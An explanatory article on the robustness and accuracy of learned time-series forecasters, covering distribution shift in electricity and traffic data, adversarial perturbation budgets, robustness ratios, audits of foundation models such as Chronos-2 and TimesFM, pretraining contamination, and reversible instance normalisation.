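# Robustness and accuracy in learned time-series forecasters: distribution shift, adversarial inputs, regularisation and adversarial training

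## What does a learned forecaster do, and when is it outside its training distribution?

Time-series forecasting predicts future values of a quantity from its past values. Grid operators forecast electricity demand, road authorities forecast traffic, and self-driving software forecasts the paths of nearby road users. A learned forecaster is a model whose parameters are fitted to past sequences, whereas older methods often relied on rules that experts wrote. Learned forecasters range from linear formulas to time-series foundation models, large networks pretrained on many kinds of series and used on new ones without further training.

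Developers usually judge a forecaster by its average error on held-out data that resemble the training data. A forecaster is robust to the extent that it stays accurate when its inputs differ from those data, whether because conditions have changed, a meter has failed or someone has tampered with the readings. Much of the research on robust forecasting is about whether developers can make a forecaster more robust without making it less accurate on ordinary data.

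### The forecasting task

The forecaster is a function f. At time t it takes a context window x, which holds the last L values of the series, and returns a prediction ŷ = f(x) of the next H values. H is called the horizon, and y denotes the values that actually follow. Many forecasters also take covariates, which are other series that help the prediction, such as temperature or the day of the week. We include these in x.

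Hourly electricity demand is the running example. In *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) forecast the load of the German state of Baden-Württemberg. Every hour, their models predict the next 96 hourly values from past load, weather and calendar information. On a much smaller scale, Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, predict a single customer's demand over the next 12 hours from the previous 84, with an average error of 6.53% of the true value.

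To train such a model, a developer cuts the historical record into many pairs (x, y) and adjusts the parameters of f to minimise the average loss over those pairs. The loss, ℓ(ŷ, y), grows as the prediction ŷ moves further from the true outcome y. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, write the objective as an expected loss over series and starting times. Because this objective averages over windows like those in the record, it does not directly constrain how f behaves on windows unlike them.

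Two standard losses are mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the errors, and mean squared error (MSE), the average of their squares. Suppose one forecaster misses by 200 megawatts (MW) in each of four hours, while another misses by 100 MW in three of them and by 500 MW in the fourth. Both have an MAE of 200 MW, but the MSE is 40,000 MW² for the first and 70,000 MW² for the second, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Hertel and colleagues train their neural networks on squared error and report absolute error. A probabilistic forecaster returns a distribution over future values and is often scored with the continuous ranked probability score. This score compares the whole distribution with the observed value, and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

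On the Baden-Württemberg data, the best learned model of Hertel and colleagues had an MAE 59.6% lower than that of a simple baseline, which copies the load at the same hour from the most recent day of the same type (workday, Saturday, or Sunday and holiday). An operator may not achieve errors this low, since the experiments assume that load readings arrive immediately and use weather data that nobody would have at forecast time.

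### Leaving the training distribution

The training distribution is the joint distribution P(x, y) from which the training pairs come. It factors as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) describes which windows occur and P(y | x) describes what follows a given window. Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution the forecaster is used on. Researchers commonly classify shifts by the factor that changes.

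In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. An example is a January colder than any in the training record, in which households still respond to cold as they always have. The relation between weather, recent load and future load is unchanged, but the forecaster receives temperatures and loads outside the range of its training data, so it must extrapolate. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Ma and Michailidis, 2026) lists seasonal fluctuation, changed operating conditions and sensor replacement as typical causes. Adapting a forecaster to extreme weather is difficult because informative examples are scarce, the true outcomes may arrive late, and rapid updates to the model can be unstable (*Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, 2026).

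In concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes, so the same past now leads to a different future. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025), a study of demand in Alberta, gives the COVID-19 pandemic as a sudden case. Lockdowns and remote work altered the load pattern, so a cold Tuesday after an ordinary Monday no longer led to the same demand as before. The study treats the adoption of renewable energy as a gradual case. As more roofs carry solar panels, for example, the measured load at an equally sunny noon falls, because the panels supply part of a household's use before the grid meter can record it. New appliances and changed habits have similar effects. On both of the datasets where Hertel and colleagues tested this, a model retrained every month had a lower error than one trained once a year.

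The two kinds of shift are easier to separate in theory than in a demand record. When a lockdown changes what follows a given window, the new demand enters the context windows within hours, so P(x) changes too. Huang and colleagues describe the two as often inextricably linked. They also stress that, with a 96-hour horizon, the full outcome of a forecast is known only four days later, when conditions may have changed again.

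Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025), in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, call the first kind of shift temporal shift and the second concept drift, while some earlier work used "concept drift" for both. Their paper and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025) both report that concept shift has been studied less in time series.

A foundation model can be outside its training distribution as soon as it is applied to a new series. Hertel and colleagues applied the foundation model Chronos-2 to the Baden-Württemberg load without further training, and it made large errors around holidays. Many Germans take the whole week before Christmas off, but 24 December is not an official holiday, and Chronos-2 overestimated the load. Extra inputs that marked long weekends and school holidays reduced its errors, but the neural networks trained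 on the local record remained more accurate.

Sensor faults need separate treatment because they corrupt the history that the forecaster receives without changing the physical process or the correct answer. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) simulates drift, noise, spikes, stuck readings, gaps and timing errors. Such faults are routine in demand data. *Developing reliable hourly electricity demand data through screening and imputation* (Ruggles, Farnham and colleagues, 2020) found that 2.2% of the hourly values US grid authorities reported to the federal government were missing and another 0.5% were negative or otherwise implausible. At one small authority, more than 16% of the reported values were identical to the value of the hour before, in runs that could last for hundreds of hours. A forecaster that receives such a run uncorrected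 has a window of perfectly flat demand, which no real grid produces.

An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone chooses for its effect on the forecast. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers an attacker who modifies a load forecaster's external inputs to push the predicted load away from a reference value when the operator needs the prediction to restore power after an outage. The attacker does not know the model and can only send it queries, which is realistic where forecasting runs as a cloud service. An attacker may want only a large error, or may steer the forecast towards a target, such as a false upward trend. A random fault of the same size usually does less damage because it is not aimed at the hours and directions to which the forecaster is most sensitive.

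### Clean error, worst-case error and the robustness ratio

Clean error is the average loss on unaltered data from the training distribution, where E denotes an average over pairs (x, y):

C(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Worst-case error requires a limit on what the attacker may do, since an attacker with no limit could replace the whole window. Let δ be the list of changes to the L values of the window. The perturbation budget used by Zhang and colleagues has two parts:

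- No single value may change by more than ε.
- At most a fraction r of the L values may change at all.

With a window of one week of hourly readings (L = 168), ε = 100 MW and r = 0.25, the attacker may alter up to 42 readings by up to 100 MW each. Zhang and colleagues argue that one limit is too coarse for a sequence because both the number of altered steps and the size of each alteration matter. They also scale ε by the variance of the window so that the same budget can apply to series of different magnitudes.

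If S is the set of all changes within the budget, worst-case error is

W(f) = E[ max over δ in S of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

The maximum is inside the average because the attacker chooses a new perturbation for every window. Researchers can rarely compute this maximum exactly for a neural network, so they run an attack algorithm and record the damage it does. The published figure is therefore normally a lower bound on W(f), and a better attack can raise it.

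The definition differs a little for faults. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of structured data faults, calculates the average loss for each setting of a fault, such as its onset, duration and size, and then takes the maximum over settings. Because the same setting applies to all windows, this measure is milder than one that picks the worst setting for each window separately.

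The robustness ratio is the error on altered inputs divided by clean error. A value of 1 means the alteration leaves the error unchanged, and 2 means it doubles the error. Zhang and colleagues report the increase in error divided by clean error, which equals the robustness ratio minus 1.

Robustness ratios can mislead when clean error is small. In *TS-Fault*, faults raised the squared error of two neural forecasters, N-BEATS and FEDformer, by similar amounts (21.1 and 23.2), but their robustness ratios were 54.6 and 22.6. N-BEATS looks more than twice as fragile largely because its clean error was lower, at 0.449 against 1.072. Error under faults can also mislead, because a forecaster may score low only because it was more accurate to begin with. Windmann and colleagues therefore report clean error, error under faults and the ratio together. A claim about robustness that gives only one of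 the three is hard to interpret.

### Regularisation and adversarial training

Regularisation is any addition to training that discourages complex or input-sensitive models. A developer may penalise large weights, add random noise to the training windows, or penalise differences in the model's output between nearby inputs. Nguyen and Raff (2018) take the last approach in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*.

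Adversarial training uses an attack during training. In Anand and Pappas's version, the developer first trains the forecaster on clean data, then generates attacks against it and continues training on the attacked windows, with the true future values as targets. This aims to lower worst-case error, whereas ordinary training lowers error on clean data.

### Why a forecast should sometimes move

Most of the theory of adversarial perturbations was developed for image classification, where a model assigns a picture to a category. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after someone changes each pixel slightly, so the correct label is constant over a small neighbourhood of the input, and any change of label within it is an error. Forecasting, however, is a form of regression, the prediction of a number, and Nguyen and Raff observe that in regression we should expect any change in the input to change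 the output somewhat.

In a toy model of demand, let z be the load's departure from its usual level for the hour, and suppose that each hour's departure is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise. The best forecast of the next hour's departure is then 0.9z. If the last reading is 100 MW higher because people have switched on more heaters, the forecast should rise by 90 MW. The same rise is an error if the extra 100 MW comes from a fault or an attack. The forecaster applies the same rule in both cases, and only outside information or an inconsistency elsewhere in the window could distinguish them.

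A forecaster that ignores its input and always predicts the usual level has a robustness ratio of exactly 1, because no attack on the window can change its forecast. However, its clean MSE is 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, times that of the best forecast. Nguyen and Raff point out more generally that a constant function is immune to attack but useless, and that a stability penalty forces a model to underfit if it makes the model's output change less with its input than the true function does.

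The definition of W(f) holds the true future y fixed while the input changes. This is reasonable for faults and tampering, since editing a stored meter reading does not alter tomorrow's demand, but it would be a poor guide to how a forecaster should respond to real changes in demand. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that covers both. It pairs each change T of the input with the change U that should follow in the output, and calls a forecaster robust if f(T(x)) is close to U(f(x)). For an attack, U leaves the forecast unchanged. When new, possibly noisy readings arrive, U shifts the forecast along in time, so that the prediction for six o'clock made at ten should roughly agree with the one made at nine. The user has to choose the right U for each change, which requires knowledge of the process behind the series.

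Insensitivity can be a fault in image classifiers too. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes changes to an input that alter the correct label but not the classifier's output. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) attributes this problem to making the classifier robust to changes larger than the distance at which the true label changes. Complete insensitivity to smaller changes is correct. The toy demand model has no such distance, because the best forecast changes with even the smallest real change in the last reading.

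## How much accuracy do forecasters lose when conditions change?

The loss depends heavily on which condition changes. In traffic experiments from 2026, some changes halved a forecaster's error, while one raised it by more than a quarter. Three common measures of how far the data had shifted did not identify the harmful change.

### Nine shifts in road traffic

Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested the foundation models Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, without further training, on three datasets from Californian road sensors. METR-LA (207 sensors in Los Angeles) and PEMS-BAY (325 in the San Francisco Bay Area) hold speeds at five-minute intervals. LargeST-SD (716 sensors in San Diego) holds vehicle counts at 15-minute intervals. The models use a sensor's last 512 readings to predict the next 12, which cover one hour of speeds or three hours of counts.

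Bishi and colleagues compared each dataset's error under reference conditions with its error after three shifts: from weekdays to weekends, from peak hours to the rest of the day, and from most of the sensors to a held-out cluster in another location. They rated the severity of each shift by comparing the reference readings with the shifted ones on three measures. Wasserstein-1 is the average distance the readings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it equals 50 if every count rises by 50 vehicles. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the mean difference is the gap between the two averages. All three measures ignore the order of the readings in time.

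| Dataset | Shift | Wasserstein-1 | Change in MAE, Chronos-2 | Change in MAE, TimesFM 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Weekend | 4.3 mph | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA | Off-peak | 6.8 mph | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| METR-LA | Held-out sensors | 5.5 mph | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY | Weekend | 4.2 mph | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY | Off-peak | 7.4 mph | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| PEMS-BAY | Held-out sensors | 3.5 mph | −19.9% | −20.1% |
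| LargeST-SD | Weekend | 55.1 vehicles | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| LargeST-SD | Off-peak | 142.2 vehicles | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| LargeST-SD | Held-out sensors | 92.6 vehicles | −26.1% | −25.7% |

The error of both models held steady or fell in seven of the nine settings. Under some other groupings of the San Diego sensors, accuracy in the last row falls instead of improving, which reduces the count to six.

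A model's error can fall after a shift simply because the new conditions are easier to forecast, so a lower error does not show that the model copes well with the shift. Off-peak traffic is easier to forecast on all three datasets, and even a historical average predicts it better. The result also depends on the error measure. On off-peak traffic in San Diego, the MAE of Chronos-2 fell by a third while its percentage error rose by 63%, because there were fewer vehicles to count. The held-out sensors in Los Angeles were harder to forecast, and all seven models in the audit did worse on them than on the full test set. The two foundation models lost less accuracy there than the historical average did. When the shift is natural, a robustness ratio also mixes the model's sensitivity with the difficulty of the new conditions.

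San Diego weekends are a clearer example of failure. The other five models all had a lower error on weekends than over the whole test period. The historical average's error, for example, fell from 27.9 to 21.6 vehicles, while Chronos-2's rose from 21.7 to 26.1, so the historical average was the more accurate of the two on weekends. Bishi and colleagues resampled whole days to allow for chance and found a 95% interval of 13% to 45% for the increase in Chronos-2's error. The interval for TimesFM was −2% to 20%, so the evidence that its error increased is weaker.

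Nearly all of the loss occurred on Saturdays, when Chronos-2's error rose by 67%, compared with 2% on Sundays. The length of the context window may explain this. At 15-minute intervals, 512 readings cover five days and eight hours, so a window that ends on Saturday morning reaches back only to the start of the working week or the evening before it. A window that ends on Sunday includes all of Saturday. Shorter windows did not fix the problem, and the audit did not test longer ones.

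Further experiments suggest that the main cause is a lack of weekend training data. When Bishi and colleagues retrained Graph WaveNet, a neural network for traffic, on only weekday data from San Diego, its weekend error was 24.7 vehicles, compared with 15.6 when they trained it on only weekend data. The amount of data does not explain the difference, because a mixed training set the same size as the weekend set gave an error of 15.4, while a weekday set of that size gave 29.3. An attempt to adapt Chronos-2 to its inputs during use slightly increased its weekend error. Using Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends gave a lower error over the full test period (20.5) than either foundation model alone.

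Bishi and colleagues registered five predictions in June 2026. One was partly correct. The shift to weekends changed the models' ranking more than the shift to off-peak hours did, but only in San Diego. Two failed, including the prediction that adaptation would recover the accuracy lost on weekends, and two were not tested. None was about how error relates to the severity of the shift, so that result is exploratory.

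### Does a larger shift do more harm?

In San Diego, the only shift that raised the error was the mildest one as measured by Wasserstein-1. Bishi and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation between severity and change in error across all the settings. It is 1 if the two rank the shifts in the same order and −1 if in opposite orders. Over the 18 combinations of model and shift, it was −0.51 when severity was measured by Wasserstein-1, −0.24 by Kolmogorov–Smirnov and −0.44 by the mean difference.

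These negative correlations do not show that milder shifts do more harm. The two models' results on the same shift are not independent, and averaging them leaves nine data points. The correlation for Wasserstein-1 is then −0.47 (p = 0.20), and with nine points only a correlation beyond about ±0.7 would be statistically significant. Much of the negative relation comes from off-peak traffic, which differs greatly from peak traffic but is easy to forecast. When Bishi and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy relative to the historical average, the correlation was +0.02. The audit therefore gives no sign that severity predicts harm, but it is too small to rule out a moderate relation.

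Bishi and colleagues attribute the result to instance normalisation. Both models rescale each window by its own mean and standard deviation, which removes changes in level and scale that make up much of the Wasserstein distance between raw readings. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the correlation was still negative (−0.56 for Wasserstein-1) when the audit computed the distances on rescaled windows. Another likely reason is that these measures ignore time order. A Saturday without a morning rush can have a similar spread of counts to a Friday, even though the counts rise and fall at different hours.

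An earlier study found the opposite relation. In *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025) trained two forecasters, Lag-Llama and PatchTST, on one dataset at a time and tested them on 30 datasets. The correlation between a test dataset's distance from the training dataset and the loss on it was above 0.60 when the training dataset recorded traffic or electricity, but negative when it recorded Uber trips.

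Both results can hold, because the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues compared whole datasets, from exchange rates to Covid deaths, whereas the audit compared conditions on the same roads. Chen and colleagues' distance measure also includes some information about time order, because they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to windows of 48 steps, which captures how readings at different steps vary together. They measured how far the test data lay from the training data. The audit measured the distance between two parts of a test set, neither of which need resemble the pretraining data of Chronos-2 or TimesFM.

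Bishi and colleagues suggest that differences in level and scale explain the earlier correlation. This explanation fits only partly, because Chen and colleagues had already rescaled the data to run from 0 to 1. Some of their correlation may also arise because certain datasets are both unusual and hard for any model to forecast. A distance of this kind may help an operator choose a training dataset, but it is a poor guide to which days of the week need checking.

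### Errors at regime changes

Chronos-2 forecasts transport data well on average. Bishi and colleagues report that it matched or beat other methods across the ten datasets that Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues (2026) used. But an average over a whole test set mainly reflects accuracy in the most common conditions, which on most roads means free-flowing traffic.

In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) classed each test period as free-flowing if all speeds were above 55 mph, congested if all were below 25 mph, and a transition otherwise. They tested two earlier Chronos models and Moirai, another foundation model, on METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, using sensors on roads that are often congested. On PEMS-BAY, the models' average error an hour ahead was about 3 mph overall but about 11 mph in transitions.

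The forecasts were also overconfident. A 90% prediction interval should contain the true speed nine times out of ten, but in transitions on PEMS-BAY, the intervals of one Chronos model contained it only 55% of the time. This happened because traffic at the edge of congestion tends either to keep its speed or to slow sharply. Traffic moving at 55 mph before the morning rush may hold that speed or drop to 15 mph, but the models produced a single interval centred between the two, at speeds that rarely last. Widening the intervals in response to recent misses raised coverage by only one to three percentage points. Mixing in past outcomes from the same sensor raised it to 71%, but made the intervals about 50–80% wider.

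A baseline that only looks up what followed similar speeds in the past had almost the same average error in transitions (11.05 mph) as the foundation models, because neither method could predict which way the traffic would go. The large error is therefore not itself evidence of poor generalisation. However, the baseline's intervals reached 82% coverage, so the record contained information about the two outcomes that the foundation models did not use.

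Artificial data let researchers change one property of a series and keep the rest fixed. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes, 2026) tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 on generated series whose trend reverses after a fixed number of steps, from 5 to 100, using a window of 200 steps. Both models failed abruptly on this pattern, though they handled steady oscillations well in some configurations. They also tended to overestimate persistence, the degree to which a series stays near its recent values.

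### Unfamiliar frequencies

Any series is a sum of regular cycles of different lengths, and its dominant frequencies are those of the strongest cycles. In cycles per time step, these frequencies depend on the sampling rate, since a daily cycle takes 24 steps in hourly data and 288 in five-minute data. Rescaling the values in a window does not change its dominant frequencies.

In *Frequency Matters*, Wang, Ennadir and colleagues (2025) argue that foundation models often fail when the dominant frequencies of a new series are rare in the pretraining data, a mismatch they call spectral shift. In their main case, from mobile gaming, foundation models predicted players' engagement less accurately than models trained on the game's own data. According to Paper Notes' summary of the paper, the foundation model, MOMENT-small, predicted with 76% accuracy whether a player would make a purchase, compared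 with 94% for a PatchTST trained on the game. The game's dominant frequencies barely overlapped with those of the pretraining data, but game records also differ from public datasets in many other ways.

To isolate the effect of frequency, the researchers built artificial signals from sine waves, with one group inside the frequency range of a pretraining dataset and the other outside it. They kept MOMENT's parameters fixed and trained a small output layer to recover the sum of the frequencies in each signal. According to Paper Notes, the squared error was between 10% and 78% higher for the unfamiliar range across all four pretraining datasets. This is evidence that the model represents unfamiliar frequencies less well. It does not show how much accuracy forecasters lose, because neither the game task nor the artificial one involved forecasting, and both used a single model.

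*Beyond Earthbound Benchmarks* tested four foundation models on satellite telemetry, a domain unfamiliar to them, and most beat a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last cycle. At lower sampling frequencies, the single-number forecasts became less accurate but the probabilistic forecasts improved.

### What counts as outside the distribution?

Identifying a distribution shift requires some knowledge of the training data. A Saturday is clearly new to a network trained on San Diego weekdays, but Jander and colleagues note that when a model is pretrained on a huge and varied collection of series, it is not obvious what the training distribution is or what would fall outside it. The traffic audit avoids this problem by using weekdays as its reference. It can show that a model is worse on Saturdays, but not whether San Diego Saturdays are outside the model's pretraining distribution.

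Even with complete knowledge of the training corpus, it would be hard to tell whether an input to a general forecaster is faulty. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Universal Time Series Foundation Models Rest on a Category Error* that no sequence of numbers is invalid in every domain. A run of zeros from an industrial battery suggests a disconnected sensor, while the same run in a shop's sales may only mean that the shop has closed for the night. A forecaster built for one power grid could treat perfectly flat demand as a fault, but a general forecaster has been trained on legitimate flat series from other domains.

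In the notation of the previous section, P(y | x) for a foundation model is an average over all the domains in its corpus. A new series may contain only familiar windows but continue in a way that is unusual for that average. Comparing input windows cannot detect this shift, because it is in P(y | x) rather than P(x). More data of the same kind would not help unless the model also receives information about where the series comes from.

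Dai and colleagues go further and argue that a universal model can learn little more than generic smoothing, because the rules of different domains contradict each other. The results on satellite telemetry and the comparisons with classical methods described below are evidence against the strong form of this claim. Dai and colleagues accept that pretraining can work across related domains, such as energy load and traffic.

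### Test data in the pretraining corpus

A foundation model may also have trained on the data that researchers use to test it. Moirai's published pretraining corpus includes PEMS-BAY and LargeST. Bishi and colleagues could not check whether Chronos-2 and TimesFM had trained on them. Any such exposure could affect both sides of each comparison, so it is unlikely to explain the weekend failure. However, the models' errors might be higher on roads that were not in their training data.

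Searching a corpus for a dataset's name can miss such contamination because, as *TSFMAudit* (2026) notes, the same signal can reappear under another name or on another scale. Contamination can also be indirect, when the corpus contains a closely related series, such as one from a neighbouring rain gauge that recorded the same storms.

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, estimated the effect using American rain gauges. They matched 299 windows value by value to the training files of the original Chronos models, and compared them with 300 windows from nearby gauges that were not in the corpus. The models did slightly worse on the gauges they had trained on, whose rainfall was harder to predict. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues put an upper limit of 5.2% on how much having trained on a gauge improved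 the models' training loss, or 5.7% if they allowed for neighbouring gauges sharing weather.

The limit is low probably because each day of these records appeared only about once in pretraining. When Yang and colleagues inserted exact copies of a window into the training data of several foundation models, most needed between 8 and 80 exposures before they predicted it measurably better. Other cases may differ, since Yang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a small model's error changed by about 12% on average, depending on whether its training data included correlated series from the same period.

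Testing on data recorded after a model's release rules out direct contamination, but later data can be easier or harder to forecast for other reasons. Chronos's loss was about 8% lower on rainfall from 2024 onwards than on rainfall from 2010–2014 at the same group of stations, although it cannot have trained on the later data. A control group can help show whether the later data are harder. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) compares errors on search trends before and after June 2024, when two language models' training data ended. The language models' errors rose by about 13%, while those of two time-series models with no exposure to either period changed by less than 2%, so the later data were probably not much harder to forecast.

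*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compared six pretrained models with seven other methods on 2026 data that postdate every model's release. Pretrained models ranked first on five of the seven groups of series, those covering Wikipedia page views, weather and air quality. On Danish electricity data, the classical Theta method ranked first, but the best pretrained models were statistically tied with it. On exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from a seasonal naive forecast.

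These wins show that pretrained models can forecast values they have never seen, but not that they can forecast unfamiliar kinds of series. The largest gain was on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the best pretrained model's error was 28% below that of the best classical method. Page views make up most of TimesFM's pretraining corpus, according to its developers. The TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places above the Chronos models on Wikipedia series and only 0.09 places above them elsewhere. This comparison does not prove that familiarity with page views is the cause, because some other feature of TimesFM's design could suit them.

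The evidence on simpler explanations conflicts. *Spectral Predictability as a Fast Reliability Indicator* (2025) reports that large pretrained models lose their advantage on series whose frequency content makes them hard to predict. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that neither spectral entropy, a related measure, nor the strength of the seasonal cycle explained their results. They conclude that benchmarks need data from whole domains absent from a model's training corpus, as well as data from later dates. Outside researchers can build such a test only if developers disclose what the corpus contains.

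## Does rescaling each input window protect a forecaster?

Chronos-2, TimesFM and many smaller neural networks rescale each context window before they forecast. A short proof shows which distribution shifts this makes harmless. Rescaling also discards the level of the series and allows one faulty reading to distort the whole window.

### Reversible instance normalisation

The older practice, standard normalisation, subtracts one mean from all the data and divides by one standard deviation, both calculated over the training set. If demand grows after training, these two numbers are out of date. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, proposed a method known as RevIN, which takes both numbers from the window itself:

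1. Calculate the mean m and the standard deviation s of the readings in the window.
2. Subtract m from each reading and divide by s.
3. Pass the rescaled window to the network g, which predicts the future on the same scale.
4. Multiply the prediction by s and add m.

The whole forecaster is therefore

f(x) = s · g((x − m)/s) + m

Suppose a window of demand has a mean of 6,000 MW and a standard deviation of 800 MW. A reading of 7,200 MW enters the network as 1.5, and if the network predicts 0.5 for the next hour, the forecast is 6,400 MW. The original method also multiplies the values by a learned number α and adds a learned number β after step 2, then reverses both operations before step 4.

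### What the rescaling guarantees

Take any window x, multiply every reading by a positive number a, and add b. The mean changes from m to am + b and the standard deviation from s to as. The rescaled window is then

((ax + b) − (am + b)) / (as) = (x − m)/s

which is what the network received before. Its output is also the same as before, and step 4 now uses the new mean and standard deviation:

f(ax + b) = as · g((x − m)/s) + am + b = a f(x) + b

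This property is called affine equivariance. It holds for any network g, trained or untrained, and α and β do not affect it because they can be treated as part of g. Bishi and colleagues checked it on the released foundation models. Doubling a real window exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecast. Adding 1,000 to every value changed the model's error by 0.78%, which they attribute to low-precision arithmetic. TimesFM deviated by less than two parts in ten million.

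If every value in the window and the future rises by 500 MW, the forecast also rises by 500 MW and the error stays the same. If demand doubles throughout, the absolute error doubles but the percentage error does not change. Both results hold for shifts of any size, even if the training data contain nothing like them.

The guarantee holds only when the future changes in the same way as the window. It does not cover concept shift or a change of shape. A change of shape also alters the rescaled window, so Chronos-2 could still lose accuracy on San Diego Saturdays. Equivariance is the wrong behaviour when a faulty meter reads 100 MW too high throughout the window, because it raises the forecast by 100 MW too.

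### Which parts of RevIN help?

Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, trained PatchTST with different kinds of normalisation and tested it on later dates and on customers or sensors absent from training. The table gives the MSE for 24-step forecasts from input windows of 168 steps. Units differ between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

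| Dataset | No normalisation | Standard normalisation | RevIN | RevIN, loss on rescaled values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 61.16 | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Solar | 2.74 | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Traffic | 14.44 | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.27 |

RevIN greatly reduced the error of electricity consumption forecasts, where customers differ widely in scale. Part of this gain is specific to PatchTST, which failed to converge on the raw electricity data. For DLinear, a linear model, RevIN reduced the error of 504-step electricity forecasts only from 1.57 to 1.43.

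The learned numbers α and β were redundant, since removing them changed the error by at most 0.01 on any of the three datasets. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Non-stationary Transformers*, had already found them redundant on six datasets.

The last column of the table concerns the training loss. RevIN normally calculates the loss after step 4, in the original units, so a window with ten times the standard deviation can count a hundred times as much in the squared error. When Berthelier and colleagues calculated the loss on the rescaled values instead, the electricity error, still measured in the original units, fell by a further 37%. They suggest that the model generalises better when quiet and volatile windows have equal weight.

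On road traffic, Berthelier and colleagues found that standard normalisation gave better forecasts than RevIN at every window length and horizon they tried, and RevIN's error was 12% higher in the setting shown. They suggest that this is because instance normalisation increased the statistical distance between training and test windows from 0.32 to 0.92. This explanation is doubtful, since standard normalisation increased the same distance to 1.39 and still gave better forecasts. The distance also depends on the units of the data, so dividing every reading by the same constant changes it without changing the shift.

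### When the level matters

A more likely explanation is that the level of traffic helps to predict its future, and RevIN removes the level from the network's input. In the toy demand model from the first section, a departure from the usual level shrinks by a tenth each hour on average. If one window is 100 MW above another at every hour, the best forecasts for 24 hours ahead therefore differ by only 0.9²⁴ × 100, or about 8 MW. With instance normalisation, a forecaster's predictions for the two windows must differ by the full 100 MW. This guarantee protects the forecaster when the usual level changes, but makes its forecasts less accurate when that level is stable.

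Berthelier and colleagues give saturation as another example. Suppose a power line can carry at most 100 MW. The load rises steadily from 40 to 50 MW in one window and from 90 to 100 MW in another. The first load can continue to 60 MW, while the second must level off. Both windows are identical after rescaling, so the network predicts the same further rise for both. If the two cases are equally common, the forecast with the lowest squared error is a rise of 5 MW, which is wrong both times. More training data would not help, because rescaling removes the information that distinguishes the two cases.

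Liu and colleagues call this loss of information over-stationarisation. They studied it in transformers, which use attention scores to compare the time steps of a window with each other. Two windows that differ only in level and scale produce identical scores after rescaling. Their remedy keeps the rescaling but adds a small network that receives the original window with its mean and standard deviation. This network returns a factor that multiplies all the scores and a list of numbers to add to them. In an idealised linear case, they show that the factor should equal the window's variance, because rescaling divides the scores by the variance.

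On ETTm2, which records the load and oil temperature of power transformers in China, this reduced the average MSE over four horizons from 0.461 to 0.306. On daily exchange rates, the average fell from 0.569 to 0.461, although nearly nine-tenths of that reduction came from the longest horizon, 720 days. It fell by only about 2% each on electricity consumption and traffic. *Exploring Over-stationarization in Deep Learning-based Bus/Tram Arrival Time Prediction* (2025) similarly argues for restoring the lost information when predicting arrival times.

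Giving the network m and s restores the level but removes the guarantee of equivariance, because the proof requires that the network receive only the rescaled window. An unfamiliar level is then an unfamiliar input again.

### When the future has a different mean

RevIN also uses the window's mean and standard deviation to restore the forecast to its original scale. If demand climbs throughout the horizon, its future mean will be higher than the window's mean, and the network has to predict the difference. *Dish-TS* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses one small network to estimate the level and scale of the window and another to predict those of the future values. During training, an extra penalty pulls the predicted level towards the true future mean. With Autoformer as the forecaster, Dish-TS had an MSE 8% to 36% lower than RevIN across four datasets and three horizons.

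Later tests of Dish-TS were much less favourable. *NoRIN* (Zhang and Xiao, 2026) compared several normalisers on six forecasters. For 336-day forecasts of exchange rates with PatchTST, RevIN had an MSE of 0.37, while Dish-TS averaged 6.07 with a standard deviation of 8.30 over three training runs. With DLinear, Dish-TS was stable and sometimes better than RevIN. Zhang and Xiao were testing a rival method of their own and note that the training budget may have affected the result, but such large variation between runs suggests that the extra networks in Dish-TS are hard to train.

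Dish-TS also keeps only part of the guarantee. In its simplest version, doubling every reading still doubles the forecast, but adding a constant to every reading does not necessarily shift the forecast by the same amount.

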